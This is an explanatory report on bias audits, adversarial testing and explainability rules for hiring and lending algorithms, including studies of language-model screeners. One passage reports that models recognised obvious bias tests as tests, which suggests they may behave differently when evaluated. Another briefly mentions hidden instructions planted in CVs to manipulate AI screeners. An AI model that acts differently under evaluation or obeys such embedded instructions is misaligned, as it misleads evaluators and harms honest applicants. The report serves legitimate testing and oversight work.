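| Employers with good ratios | Share of them that publish | Employers with poor ratios | Share of them that publish |
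|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10% | 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 18% | 500 | 2% |
| 300 | 30% | 700 | 1.4% |

A reader who sees a 90% pass rate cannot tell whether 90%, 50% or 30% of the employers have good ratios. The odds of a good result among published audits equal the odds in the whole market multiplied by a ratio of publication rates:

$$\frac{\text{good published}}{\text{poor published}}=\frac{\text{good in market}}{\text{poor in market}}\times\frac{\text{publication rate if good}}{\text{publication rate if poor}}$$

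In the second market, the true odds are 1 to 1. Employers with good ratios are nine times as likely to publish, so the published odds are 9 to 1.

Employers sometimes publish poor results, since 53% of the real audits included a ratio below 0.8. But they have a reason not to, because a published table can help a rejected applicant start a discrimination claim. An employer that wrongly publishes nothing risks a fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day, as DLA Piper notes, but only if the city finds out. The published audits therefore probably show better results than the market as a whole, though nobody knows by how much.

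Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator, which would post them all in one place. They also want old audits to stay online, because employers and auditors had replaced earlier results at the same web address. A central collection would stop employers from quietly removing a poor result, but it would still omit every employer that had decided the law did not apply. The city could estimate how many of those decisions are wrong by inspecting a random sample of employers that have published no audit.

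### How New York enforced the law

The Comptroller's office examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and published its results in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt give a detailed account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which would benefit from stricter enforcement because it sells Local Law 144 audits. The firm produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

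The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies whose audits appeared in lists from Cornell University and the ACLU, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

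The 17 possible violations are unproven, and a single company may account for several. Still, a few borderline judgements cannot explain the difference between finding one and finding 17 in the same documents. The review also excluded the employers most likely to have ignored the law, because every company on the list had published an audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak, because a complaints system that loses three-quarters of test calls would produce little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. Timko and Schmidt report that the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult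 technical experts, and use interviews and demonstrations of tools in its investigations.

The agency declined to study why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations nobody had complained about. It also declined to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had identified, though it might review some. The accepted changes should therefore help applicants who already know that a tool screened them, but will do less about employers that disclose nothing.

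The city has since ordered a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees (City of New York, *Local Law 25 of 2026*, 2026). In an August 2026 legal overview, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still described the Comptroller's audit, then eight months old, as the notable development under Local Law 144.

### California's rules for auditors

New York requires audits but does little to control who may perform them. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws regulating AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. Neither law, however, requires a company to have its system audited.

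California's SB 813 creates the status of "independent verification organisation" for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write the criteria for this status by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and can operate free of the assessed company's control. These organisations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

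AB 1405 applies to audits that check the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A bias audit that an employer commissions to check its compliance with California's discrimination rules could qualify, although the law does not mention bias audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out these audits.

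Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work or have an interest in the client that would impair their judgement. They cannot assign an audit to anyone who, as the client's employee, was responsible for its subject matter in the previous 12 months. Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the client while working on its audit. An earlier version would have also barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, which would have better protected against auditors going easy on a future employer. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

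The most useful rule requires each report to describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the evidence or systems available to the auditor. Auditors who only queried a system could no longer let readers assume they had seen applicants' records. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and neither law requires the client to publish it, so clients could continue to publish selectively.

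The first version of SB 813 offered companies civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system if they voluntarily had it certified, according to Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) staff. That would have put auditors under heavy pressure to certify their clients. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

#### Supporters and critics

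The philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network (2026) supported both bills as "a thoughtful and durable framework". OpenAI also supported them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). In a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405, the bill author's office compares AI audits to financial audits, which reduce risks in capital markets. The comparison holds for conflicts of interest, since companies pay their financial auditors too, but less well for methods, since AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

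The Business Software Alliance (2026) opposed SB 813 as premature. Its members include OpenAI and Workday, the defendant in Derek Mobley's case. The Alliance argues that California should first decide which uses of AI need independent checks and what those checks should examine. It also objects that the law sets few minimum qualifications for the special status. Applicants do not need a record of successful assessments or independently validated methods, yet customers and courts may treat the state's designation as a sign of quality.

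The objection about qualifications is sound, though the agency can still answer it when it writes the criteria. New York's experience weakens the objection about timing. The city required audits before auditors had agreed on basic matters such as which comparison group to use, and employers published random numbers as evidence about their tools.

The Alliance also expects the voluntary system to become compulsory in practice. If courts consider an audit relevant, companies may feel they need one to defend themselves. The Alliance asked lawmakers to state that the absence of an audit cannot by itself establish fault, but the enacted text says only that failing to meet a standard does not create liability on its own. The law may need some of this pressure to have any effect, because a company that expects a poor result has little other reason to volunteer for an audit.

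As an alternative, the Alliance supports requiring companies to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own high-risk systems. Those assessments could cover more than a bias audit, and company staff would have better access than most outsiders. But the audits would be internal, so the public would again depend on the company to choose what to examine and what to disclose.

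## Adversarial testing: searching for failures

Even an honest, independent bias audit can miss a serious fault. Suppose Ruth's employer receives 10,000 applications a year, and its screening tool misreads and rejects every CV laid out in two columns. If 100 men and 100 women use that layout, the fault lowers both groups' selection rates by about the same small amount, so the impact ratio barely changes. A tester who tries a two-column CV will find the problem in minutes.

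Adversarial testers look for the worst a system can do to anyone, whereas a bias audit measures how it treats groups on average. Testers deliberately pick unusual cases because ordinary ones seldom fail, so their results aren't representative in the way an audit's must be. An adversarial test can therefore prove that a fault exists, but usually can't show how common it is.

### Running a test

A test of Ruth's screening tool might go as follows:

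1. The employer lists the harms it wants to prevent and defines a failure for each. For example, the tool fails if a CV's score changes by more than five points when only the name changes.
2. The employer chooses the testers and their access. The vendor's engineers know where the code is fragile, outsiders are more likely to question the vendor's assumptions, and recruiters know which odd CVs turn up in practice. Testers who can inspect the model can aim at its weak points, while those who can only submit CVs have to guess.
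3. The testers generate cases and run them through the same version of the tool, with the same cut-off, that the employer uses.
4. They judge which results are failures and record how to reproduce them.
5. The vendor fixes the cause, perhaps by repairing the parser, dropping an input, retraining the model or changing its internals directly. Until then, the employer can send affected applications to a person.
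6. The testers repeat the failed cases and add new ones of the same kind, in case the vendor fixed only the examples it saw. They also rerun cases that passed before, because a repair can break something else.

Failures can be hard to judge. For *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of test profiles for AI systems, experts agreed with the intended answers in 92% of lending cases and 88% of hiring cases, but only 67% of medical triage cases. A clinician objected to three triage cases labelled as clear rejections, because triage decides which patients to treat first and doesn't turn anyone away.

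Testers can generate cases in several ways:

| Kind of test | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Changes only a sign of group membership | Requests a loan for the same applicant under two names |
| Stress test | Changes the format, wording or completeness of an input | Leaves one field of a benefit claim blank |
| Subgroup search | Looks for the combination of characteristics that the system treats worst | Checks how a hiring tool treats women over 50 with foreign degrees |
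| Manipulation test | Tries to raise a score without changing the relevant facts | Rewords a weak loan application to see whether the model approves it |

### Paired tests on human recruiters

Economists have long used paired tests on employers, called correspondence studies. The largest is *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022), which also provided the comparison for repeated rejections at pymetrics. The researchers sent 83,643 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company and aimed to send every job four pairs of applications, each with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Software also assigned work history and education at random, so these differed within a pair but balanced out across the experiment.

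Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely between companies, and the 23 that the researchers identified as very probably discriminating against Black applicants accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Employers contacted men and women equally often on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

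The gaps were similar whichever outside firm ran an employer's hiring website, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening software caused the differences between companies. Their experiment covers only the first contact, so it could miss discrimination in interviews.

A paired test provides evidence of disparate treatment because the applications differ systematically only in the group membership they indicate. Such tests are therefore more useful in the United States now that the federal government has retreated from disparate impact, although Kline and colleagues think it is unclear whether these statistics alone could win a case.

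### Language models as CV screeners

Software makes paired tests much easier, because a tester can submit exactly the same CV under two names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models this way. They made four pairs of profiles for each of 6,006 real job advertisements, giving 24,024 pairs per model. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

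Only pairs with different answers affect the gap. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant got a yes, c is the number in which only the Black-named applicant did, and n is the total number of pairs, then

$$\text{gap}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

The second formula, McNemar's test, checks whether chance could explain the imbalance. A result above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level. For GPT-3.5, released in 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, which gives a result of about 186. The gap was 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names, almost the same as the human gap.

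Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the 13 also favoured women. Gao and colleagues see a reversal between generations, probably because developers changed how they refine models after initial training. But GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023, so the starting point of that trend is based on a single model.

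The averages also hide many individual failures. GPT-5.4-mini had a gap of 0.14 points, a net difference of about 34 pairs, but every model released after 2023 gave different answers in at least 547 pairs. Most of these differences cancelled out in GPT-5.4-mini's average, but an adversarial tester would count each as a CV whose result changed with the name. Some may be random, which the tester can check by submitting the same CV twice.

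#### When the pair differs in more than the name

The result can depend on which decision the tester asks the model to make. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries from 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions that signalled different combinations of sex and ethnicity. Average estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions than for the female ones. A model might therefore shortlist women slightly more often and still suggest paying them less.

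The male and female versions also contained different descriptions, such as "decisive" and "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 CVs and four models, the researchers varied the descriptions and the identity details separately. Male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. A tester who changed the descriptions and identity details together would have attributed the whole effect to the applicant's apparent sex, although part of it came from the descriptions.

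#### Newer models and tests they recognise

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white names and those of other groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. In hiring decisions, the estimated gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error ruled out a gap much above half a point.

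The researchers checked their method by adding disparities of known size to the triage rankings. The method measured an added gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. Without such a check, a reader cannot tell whether a test found no disparity because the model is fair or because the test was too weak to detect one.

Models may also behave differently when a test is obvious. The models always ranked four identical applications equally when only the names differed. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. These ties don't prove that the models were hiding a bias, because identical applicants should tie. But they reveal little about how the models would rank real applicants, who are never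 identical. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models described the request as a bias test only 2% of the time.

### Language models as mortgage underwriters

In the best-known lending experiment, from 2024, Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real mortgage applications and made six versions of each by combining two races with three credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, 2025).

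Black applicants were 8.5 percentage points less likely to be approved than otherwise identical white applicants, and their suggested interest rates were 0.35 percentage points higher. The gaps were wider for applicants with low credit scores. The researchers estimated that a Black borrower with a credit score of 654 and a $334,000 loan would pay about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years.

This version of the test stated the applicant's race outright, which a real lender would not do. Bowen and colleagues also found disparities when they signalled race through names or cities, and saw similar patterns across eight models from three companies. Adding an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points.

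A later experiment suggests that such instructions are not a reliable fix. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took real applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations and changed the neighbourhood on each to a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area, keeping the applicant's finances the same. Across 8,373 pairs, three of four small open models rejected the minority-neighbourhood version clearly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York.

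Anti-bias instructions had mixed effects on the average gap in rejection rates, shown here in percentage points:

| Model | No instruction | "Ignore the neighbourhood" | "Act as a fair-lending examiner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in rejections, but its reasons for them differed by neighbourhood. Among New York applications it rejected in both versions, it gave the reason "Other" for 51.3% of the versions placed in Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% of those placed in white ones. A tester who looked only at approvals would have missed this difference, and an applicant would struggle to challenge a rejection explained only as "Other".

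Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models had no credit scores, which may have made them rely more on the neighbourhood. They also sent their prompts in a format the models were not trained on, which may have made the instructions less effective. The pairs were not perfectly matched, because neighbourhood income could differ slightly. The prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage directly, so a lender could remove that cue by leaving the figure out.

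These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Vohra and Ravikiran, who found no significant gap in lending tests of newer models. They used much larger models and signalled race only through names, and either difference could explain the different results.

### Automated tests for applicant-tracking systems

Applicant-tracking systems, which employers use to collect and sort applications, change too often for researchers to prepare every test by hand. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, propose automating the process. A language model writes CVs without signs of identity, some suited to the job and some not. It then adds signs of characteristics such as sex, age and disability, and the researchers compare the resulting rankings on nine measures.

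A trial of the method covered five jobs and 100 candidates, with nine altered versions of each CV. Of 90 results, 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed. Three of those four concerned the general quality of the ranking. The other came from CVs altered to suggest an older woman with a disability, which moved an average of 5.3 places in the ranking of 100.

The researchers warn that they ran the trial only once and used synthetic CVs. An arbitrary alternating rule, not a recruiter's judgement, determined which candidates counted as qualified.

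The design also cannot isolate the effect of any one characteristic, because every altered CV changes at least two at once. Another weakness is that it ranks the altered CVs only against each other. If the system took ten points off every older woman with a disability, their CVs would stay in the same order, and the ranking and shortlist measures would not detect the penalty. Only the comparison of scores would, and in this trial average scores barely changed.

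*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) presents a method for testing past decisions instead of inventing applicants. The method gives everyone the same values for sex, race and age group, recalculates their scores and flags each decision that changes. Barach tried it on US census records, treating an income above $50,000 as a job recommendation. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes would find 55% of the people who were denied a favourable result because of their protected characteristics, while choosing cases by group membership would find about 6%.

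Barach trained the models under test and used only two datasets, one of them from criminal justice. The method also misses the influence of any proxy the auditor has not listed.

### Why passing every paired test is not enough

Barach's experiment also illustrates the main limitation of paired tests. Replacing each of the census model's flagged decisions with its recalculated result meant that changing a person's recorded sex, race or age group would no longer change the decision, so the model would pass every paired test on those attributes. But its impact ratio for women rose only from 0.078 to 0.449. Education and working hours, which the method treated as legitimate qualifications, still carried information about sex.

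The same can happen with Ruth's tool. Suppose it rejects everyone with a career gap and recommends everyone else. A CV gets the same result under a man's name and a woman's name, so the tool passes the paired test. But if 10% of men and 40% of women have career gaps, it recommends 90% of men and 60% of women, an impact ratio of 0.67. The test misses this disparity because it changes the name on the CV but not the career gap, which causes the disparity.

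Some systems don't use names, so testers can't check them for bias by changing a person's name. The games at pymetrics contained no obvious sign of race, but Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants.

Such a disparity may still be lawful. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia paper, reports that automated underwriting systems that do not consider race approve minority applicants less often than white ones. It attributes most of the racial gap in lenders' rejections to differences in measured risk. A paired test cannot show whether those risk measures justify the disparity or whether the lender could use a less discriminatory alternative.

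### Stress tests

A stress test checks whether a system copes with inputs that are awkward but legitimate. Suppose a welfare claimant writes the date she left her job as 03/07/2026, meaning 3 July, and the software reads it as 7 March. Her payslips from April to June now look like undeclared work, and the software flags her for fraud. A tester can look for such faults by writing the same facts in different ways and checking that the result doesn't change. Other changes should affect the result. If deleting an essential qualification from a job application makes no difference, the system may not be using it.

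The order in which a system receives applications can also affect how it ranks them. Vohra and Ravikiran found that listing a candidate first improved their average rank by 0.11 places in a list of four, an effect at least as large as any demographic effect they measured. An employer can reduce this unfairness by having the system rank the same candidates in several random orders and averaging each candidate's ranks.

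Their test of rephrased instructions shows how easily a stress test can go wrong. Rephrasing at first seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points relative to white applicants'. But the two groups' names had appeared on different sets of applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect shrank to about 0.01 points.

### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

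Opposite gaps can cancel out across subgroups, just as they can across jobs. Suppose a tool recommends applicants as follows:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| 40 and over | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| All | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The impact ratio is 1.00 by sex and 1.00 by age, but younger women and older men each have a ratio of 0.25. Researchers call this pattern fairness gerrymandering.

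Checking every combination of characteristics is difficult because their number grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 59,048 subgroups, since a subgroup's definition can require, exclude or ignore each one. Twenty give about 3.5 billion.

Kearns and colleagues (2017) showed in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that a cleverer search cannot always avoid this problem. They measure unfairness to a subgroup by multiplying its share of the population by the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate. In the example above, younger women are a quarter of the applicants and their selection rate is 30 points below the overall 50%, so the result is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. Multiplying by population share stops a handful of unlucky people from dominating the search, but it also gives little weight to severe mistreatment of a very small group.

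Finding the subgroup with the largest result is essentially the same task as finding a simple description of people that predicts whom the tool rejects, when no description does so perfectly. Computer scientists call this second task agnostic learning, and they have strong evidence that, for some natural types of subgroup, no method can do it quickly in every case. Kearns and colleagues proved that checking all such subgroups is equally hard in the worst case.

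Real data are often easier for a system to handle than the worst case, so testers also search for failures. A tester can train a second model to predict rejections from people's characteristics, then examine the groups it predicts will be rejected most often. The tester should confirm any finding on new data, because comparing so many groups will produce false alarms. A badly treated subgroup may still exist even if the search finds nothing.

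According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments by Kearns and others found that common methods for making models fairer often equalised results for broad groups but left substantial disparities for combinations of those groups.

### Testing whether applicants can manipulate the score

In a manipulation test, the tester takes an application that the system should reject, changes it without altering the relevant facts, and checks whether it now passes. Roy and colleagues ran this kind of test by placing hidden instructions in CVs.

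The tester has to distinguish manipulation from legitimate effort. An applicant who rewrites her CV to describe real experience more clearly helps the employer, and a borrower who pays off a credit card before applying for a loan becomes less risky. A change is manipulation if it raises the score without making good performance or repayment more likely.

Manipulation harms honest applicants when places are limited. If an employer interviews the 20 highest scorers and five of them are there only because they manipulated their scores, five other people lose interviews. The best protection is usually to base scores on facts that the employer or lender can verify. Keeping the scoring method secret helps only until applicants work out what raises their scores.

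### What it means to find no failures

Suppose testers run 300 applications through Ruth's tool and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. The highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

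If a tool handles 300 test applications without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 1% of applications. Statisticians approximate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases, a method they call the rule of three. At 10,000 applications a year, a 1% failure rate would still affect 100 people. Reducing the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

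The limit for a small group is much weaker. If only six of the 300 applications came from people with a disability, the tool could fail on 39% of such applications and still have a 5% chance of handling all six correctly.

The calculation works only if the testers choose cases at random from the applications that the tool will receive and can recognise a failure, so it does not apply to a hand-guided search. If the tool mishandles two-column CVs, which 5% of applicants use, testers who never think to try one could run 3,000 cases without a failure and learn nothing about that fault. They also cannot estimate a failure rate from the faults they do find. If the tool fails on 30 of 300 deliberately awkward CVs, its failure rate on ordinary CVs could be far below 10%.

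An employer can first use a guided search, which is better at finding faults, and then use a random sample to estimate an upper limit on how often any remaining faults occur.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classes most AI systems for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits as high-risk and places its main testing duties on their providers, who are usually the vendors. Article 9 requires a provider to test the system before release, using measures and thresholds set in advance to suit the system's purpose. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, which stress tests can check. It must also resist outsiders' attempts to change its results by exploiting its weaknesses, which calls for manipulation tests.

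These articles do not specify paired tests, a minimum number of cases or outside testers. A provider could meet a threshold for overall accuracy without searching for the worst-treated subgroup. However, the Act separately requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

The Act uses the phrase "adversarial testing" in its rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 55 requires their developers to look for systemic risks, meaning very large-scale harms. In practice, testers try to get a model to help with tasks such as making biological weapons or attacking computer networks. They usually test the model itself, often before anyone has built it into a product.

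That kind of testing reveals little about hiring. A model might refuse every request for help with a weapon and still mark down applicants with career gaps. A fault might also lie in a vendor's CV parser or an employer's cut-off score, neither of which existed when the developer tested the model. So a vendor that builds a screening tool on a well-tested model still has to test the tool with CVs.

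## Interpretability requirements and what explanations reveal

An adversarial test can show that a job applicant's score drops when she puts her CV in two columns, but not why. Interpretability requirements call for the reason, or at least a way to find it. These requirements differ in who receives the information and what that person needs from it.

| Recipient | What would satisfy the rule | What the recipient still can't tell |
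|---|---|---|
| The person affected | The facts that counted most against her, stated accurately enough for her to correct or dispute them | How the system treats anyone else |
| The deployer | Documentation of the system's purpose, accuracy, known weaknesses and the meaning of its output | Why it rejected a particular applicant |
| An auditor | The rules, weights or code, and a way to run the system | How real applicants fared, unless the auditor also gets their records |

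A vendor can satisfy a rule that requires documentation and still fail one that requires explanations of individual decisions. A language-model screener might come with sixty pages of excellent documentation, but the employer would still be unable to tell Ruth why she scored 41.

### A credit scorecard worked by hand

Some models are simple enough for people to see how they reach a result. Lenders, for example, have long used scorecards. The lender adds up points for each fact about an applicant and approves anyone who reaches a pass mark. A hypothetical applicant, Maya, needs 55 points to get a loan.

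| Factor | Points | Maya's record | Maya's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | None 30, one 18, more 0 | One | 18 |
| Share of credit card limit used | Under 30%: 25; 30% to under 70%: 15; 70% or more: 5 | 75% | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 10 years or more: 20; 4 to under 10: 12; under 4: 4 | 5 years | 12 |
| Debt repayments as a share of income | Under 20%: 15; 20% to under 40%: 10; 40% or more: 0 | 25% | 10 |
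| Time at current address | 3 years or more: 10; 1 to under 3: 6; under 1: 0 | 4 months | 0 |
| Total | | | 45 |

Maya's credit application scores ten points below the pass mark, and American law entitles her to the main reasons for the denial. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, describes two acceptable ways to choose those reasons. The lender can compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Either way, it reports the factors on which she fell furthest below the average.

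| Factor | Maya | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 18 | 19 | 1 | 25 | 7 |
| Card limit used | 5 | 13 | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| Credit history | 12 | 10 | None | 12 | None |
| Debt repayments | 10 | 9 | None | 10 | None |
| Time at address | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces "card limit used" and "time at address", while the second produces "card limit used" and "late payments". Both lists are accurate and either would comply, but Maya would draw different conclusions from them.

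Unlike the two lists, a counterfactual explanation shows Maya what to do, by describing a change that would have produced a different result. She owes $3,000 on a card with a $4,000 limit. If she pays off slightly more than $200, she will be using less than 70% of her limit, gain ten points and reach exactly 55.

Maya could instead qualify by waiting until she has lived at her address for three years or until her late payment is more than two years old. Paying $200 is the smallest change only if the lender measures size by effort or time. If the lender measures by points, paying $200 ties with staying at the same address. A lender that offers counterfactuals therefore has to decide which changes are realistic. After any of these changes, Maya will be approved only if the rest of her record and the scorecard stay the same.

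### Explaining larger models

An explainable boosting machine extends the scorecard idea. Instead of a few steps for each factor, it learns a detailed curve and adds the results:

$$\text{score}=c+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_k(x_k)$$

Here c is a starting value, each x is one of the applicant's k inputs, and each f is the curve for that input. The training software builds the curves from many small decision trees, working through the inputs in turn, and can add terms for pairs of inputs. Anyone can plot a curve and see, for example, how the score changes with income. Amsterdam's Smart Check, used for welfare, was a model of this type.

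Models such as large neural networks have no such curves to plot, so vendors use post-hoc methods. Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. The best-known version, SHAP, borrows a method from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members. It starts with a comparison applicant, switches the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values, and records how much each switch changes the score. Since the order can matter, it averages over every order:

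$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{k!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(\text{inputs before } i,\text{ plus } i)-v(\text{inputs before } i)\big]$$

The result, φ, is the share of the score assigned to input i, and v is the model's average output when only the listed inputs have the real applicant's values.

Suppose a hiring model adds 40 points if an applicant has both a forklift certificate and warehouse experience, and nothing if she has only one. SHAP compares an applicant who has both with one who has neither. If it adds the certificate first, the score doesn't change until it adds the experience, so experience gets all 40 points. In the opposite order, the certificate gets them. Averaging the two orders gives each input 20 points. A counterfactual explanation would instead show that the applicant would lose all 40 points if she lacked just one of the two.

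For a scorecard like Maya's, the SHAP value for each factor is her points minus the comparison group's average points. The CFPB's second method therefore gives the same ranking as SHAP when the comparison group is all applicants. Her two lists of reasons differed only because the lender changed the comparison group.

Counterfactuals also work on opaque models. Software alters an application repeatedly until the decision changes, so it needs only query access.

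Researchers can also study a neural network's internal representations. A language model converts each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through a series of layers. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to concepts such as an applicant's sex. This work requires full access to the model, and the findings are mostly useful to engineers and auditors.

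### American rules on reasons for refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders that refuse credit to give applicants the specific, principal reasons or tell them how to obtain those reasons. Under Regulation B, lenders normally have 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of the decision. They can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

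According to the CFPB commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored, and must include every principal one. The lender must disclose even a factor that may puzzle the applicant, such as the age of her car. But it doesn't have to explain how the factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

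A lender that relied on a credit score from an outside agency has a separate duty under the Fair Credit Reporting Act to disclose the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. These factors explain the score, not the lender's decision, so disclosing them doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons for that decision.

The CFPB once gave more detailed advice about complex models. Its Circular 2022-03 said that lenders had to give specific reasons for adverse credit decisions, even if they did not understand their algorithms well enough to identify those reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders could not tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one. If a model refused someone credit because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague. "Purchasing history" would probably also be too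 vague if the model cut someone's credit limit because of where he shopped.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. On the same day it also withdrew Circular 2024-06, on background dossiers and algorithmic scores in hiring.

Lenders still have a duty to give reasons after the withdrawals. The circulars were policy statements that imposed no requirements of their own, and the statute and commentary they interpreted remain in force. The April 2026 rule that removed the effects test does not seem to have changed this duty either. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists the rule's main subjects as disparate impact, statements that discourage applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes. But lenders have gained some room to argue about how specific a reason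 must be when a model uses hundreds of unusual inputs, because the commentary doesn't say.

Job applicants have weaker rights. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers employers that reject someone because of a consumer report, such as a background check bought from an outside agency. No federal law gives rejected applicants a general right to reasons, so an American employer whose own software scored Ruth 41 could usually decline to explain.

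### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

European law entitles people to more than a list of factors, at least when the decision is automated. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. An Austrian court found that the credit agency had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires, and another court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what that meant in practice.

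The Court answered on 27 February 2025. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release, says the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise or intelligible explanation. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of explanation Maya's $200 figure provides.

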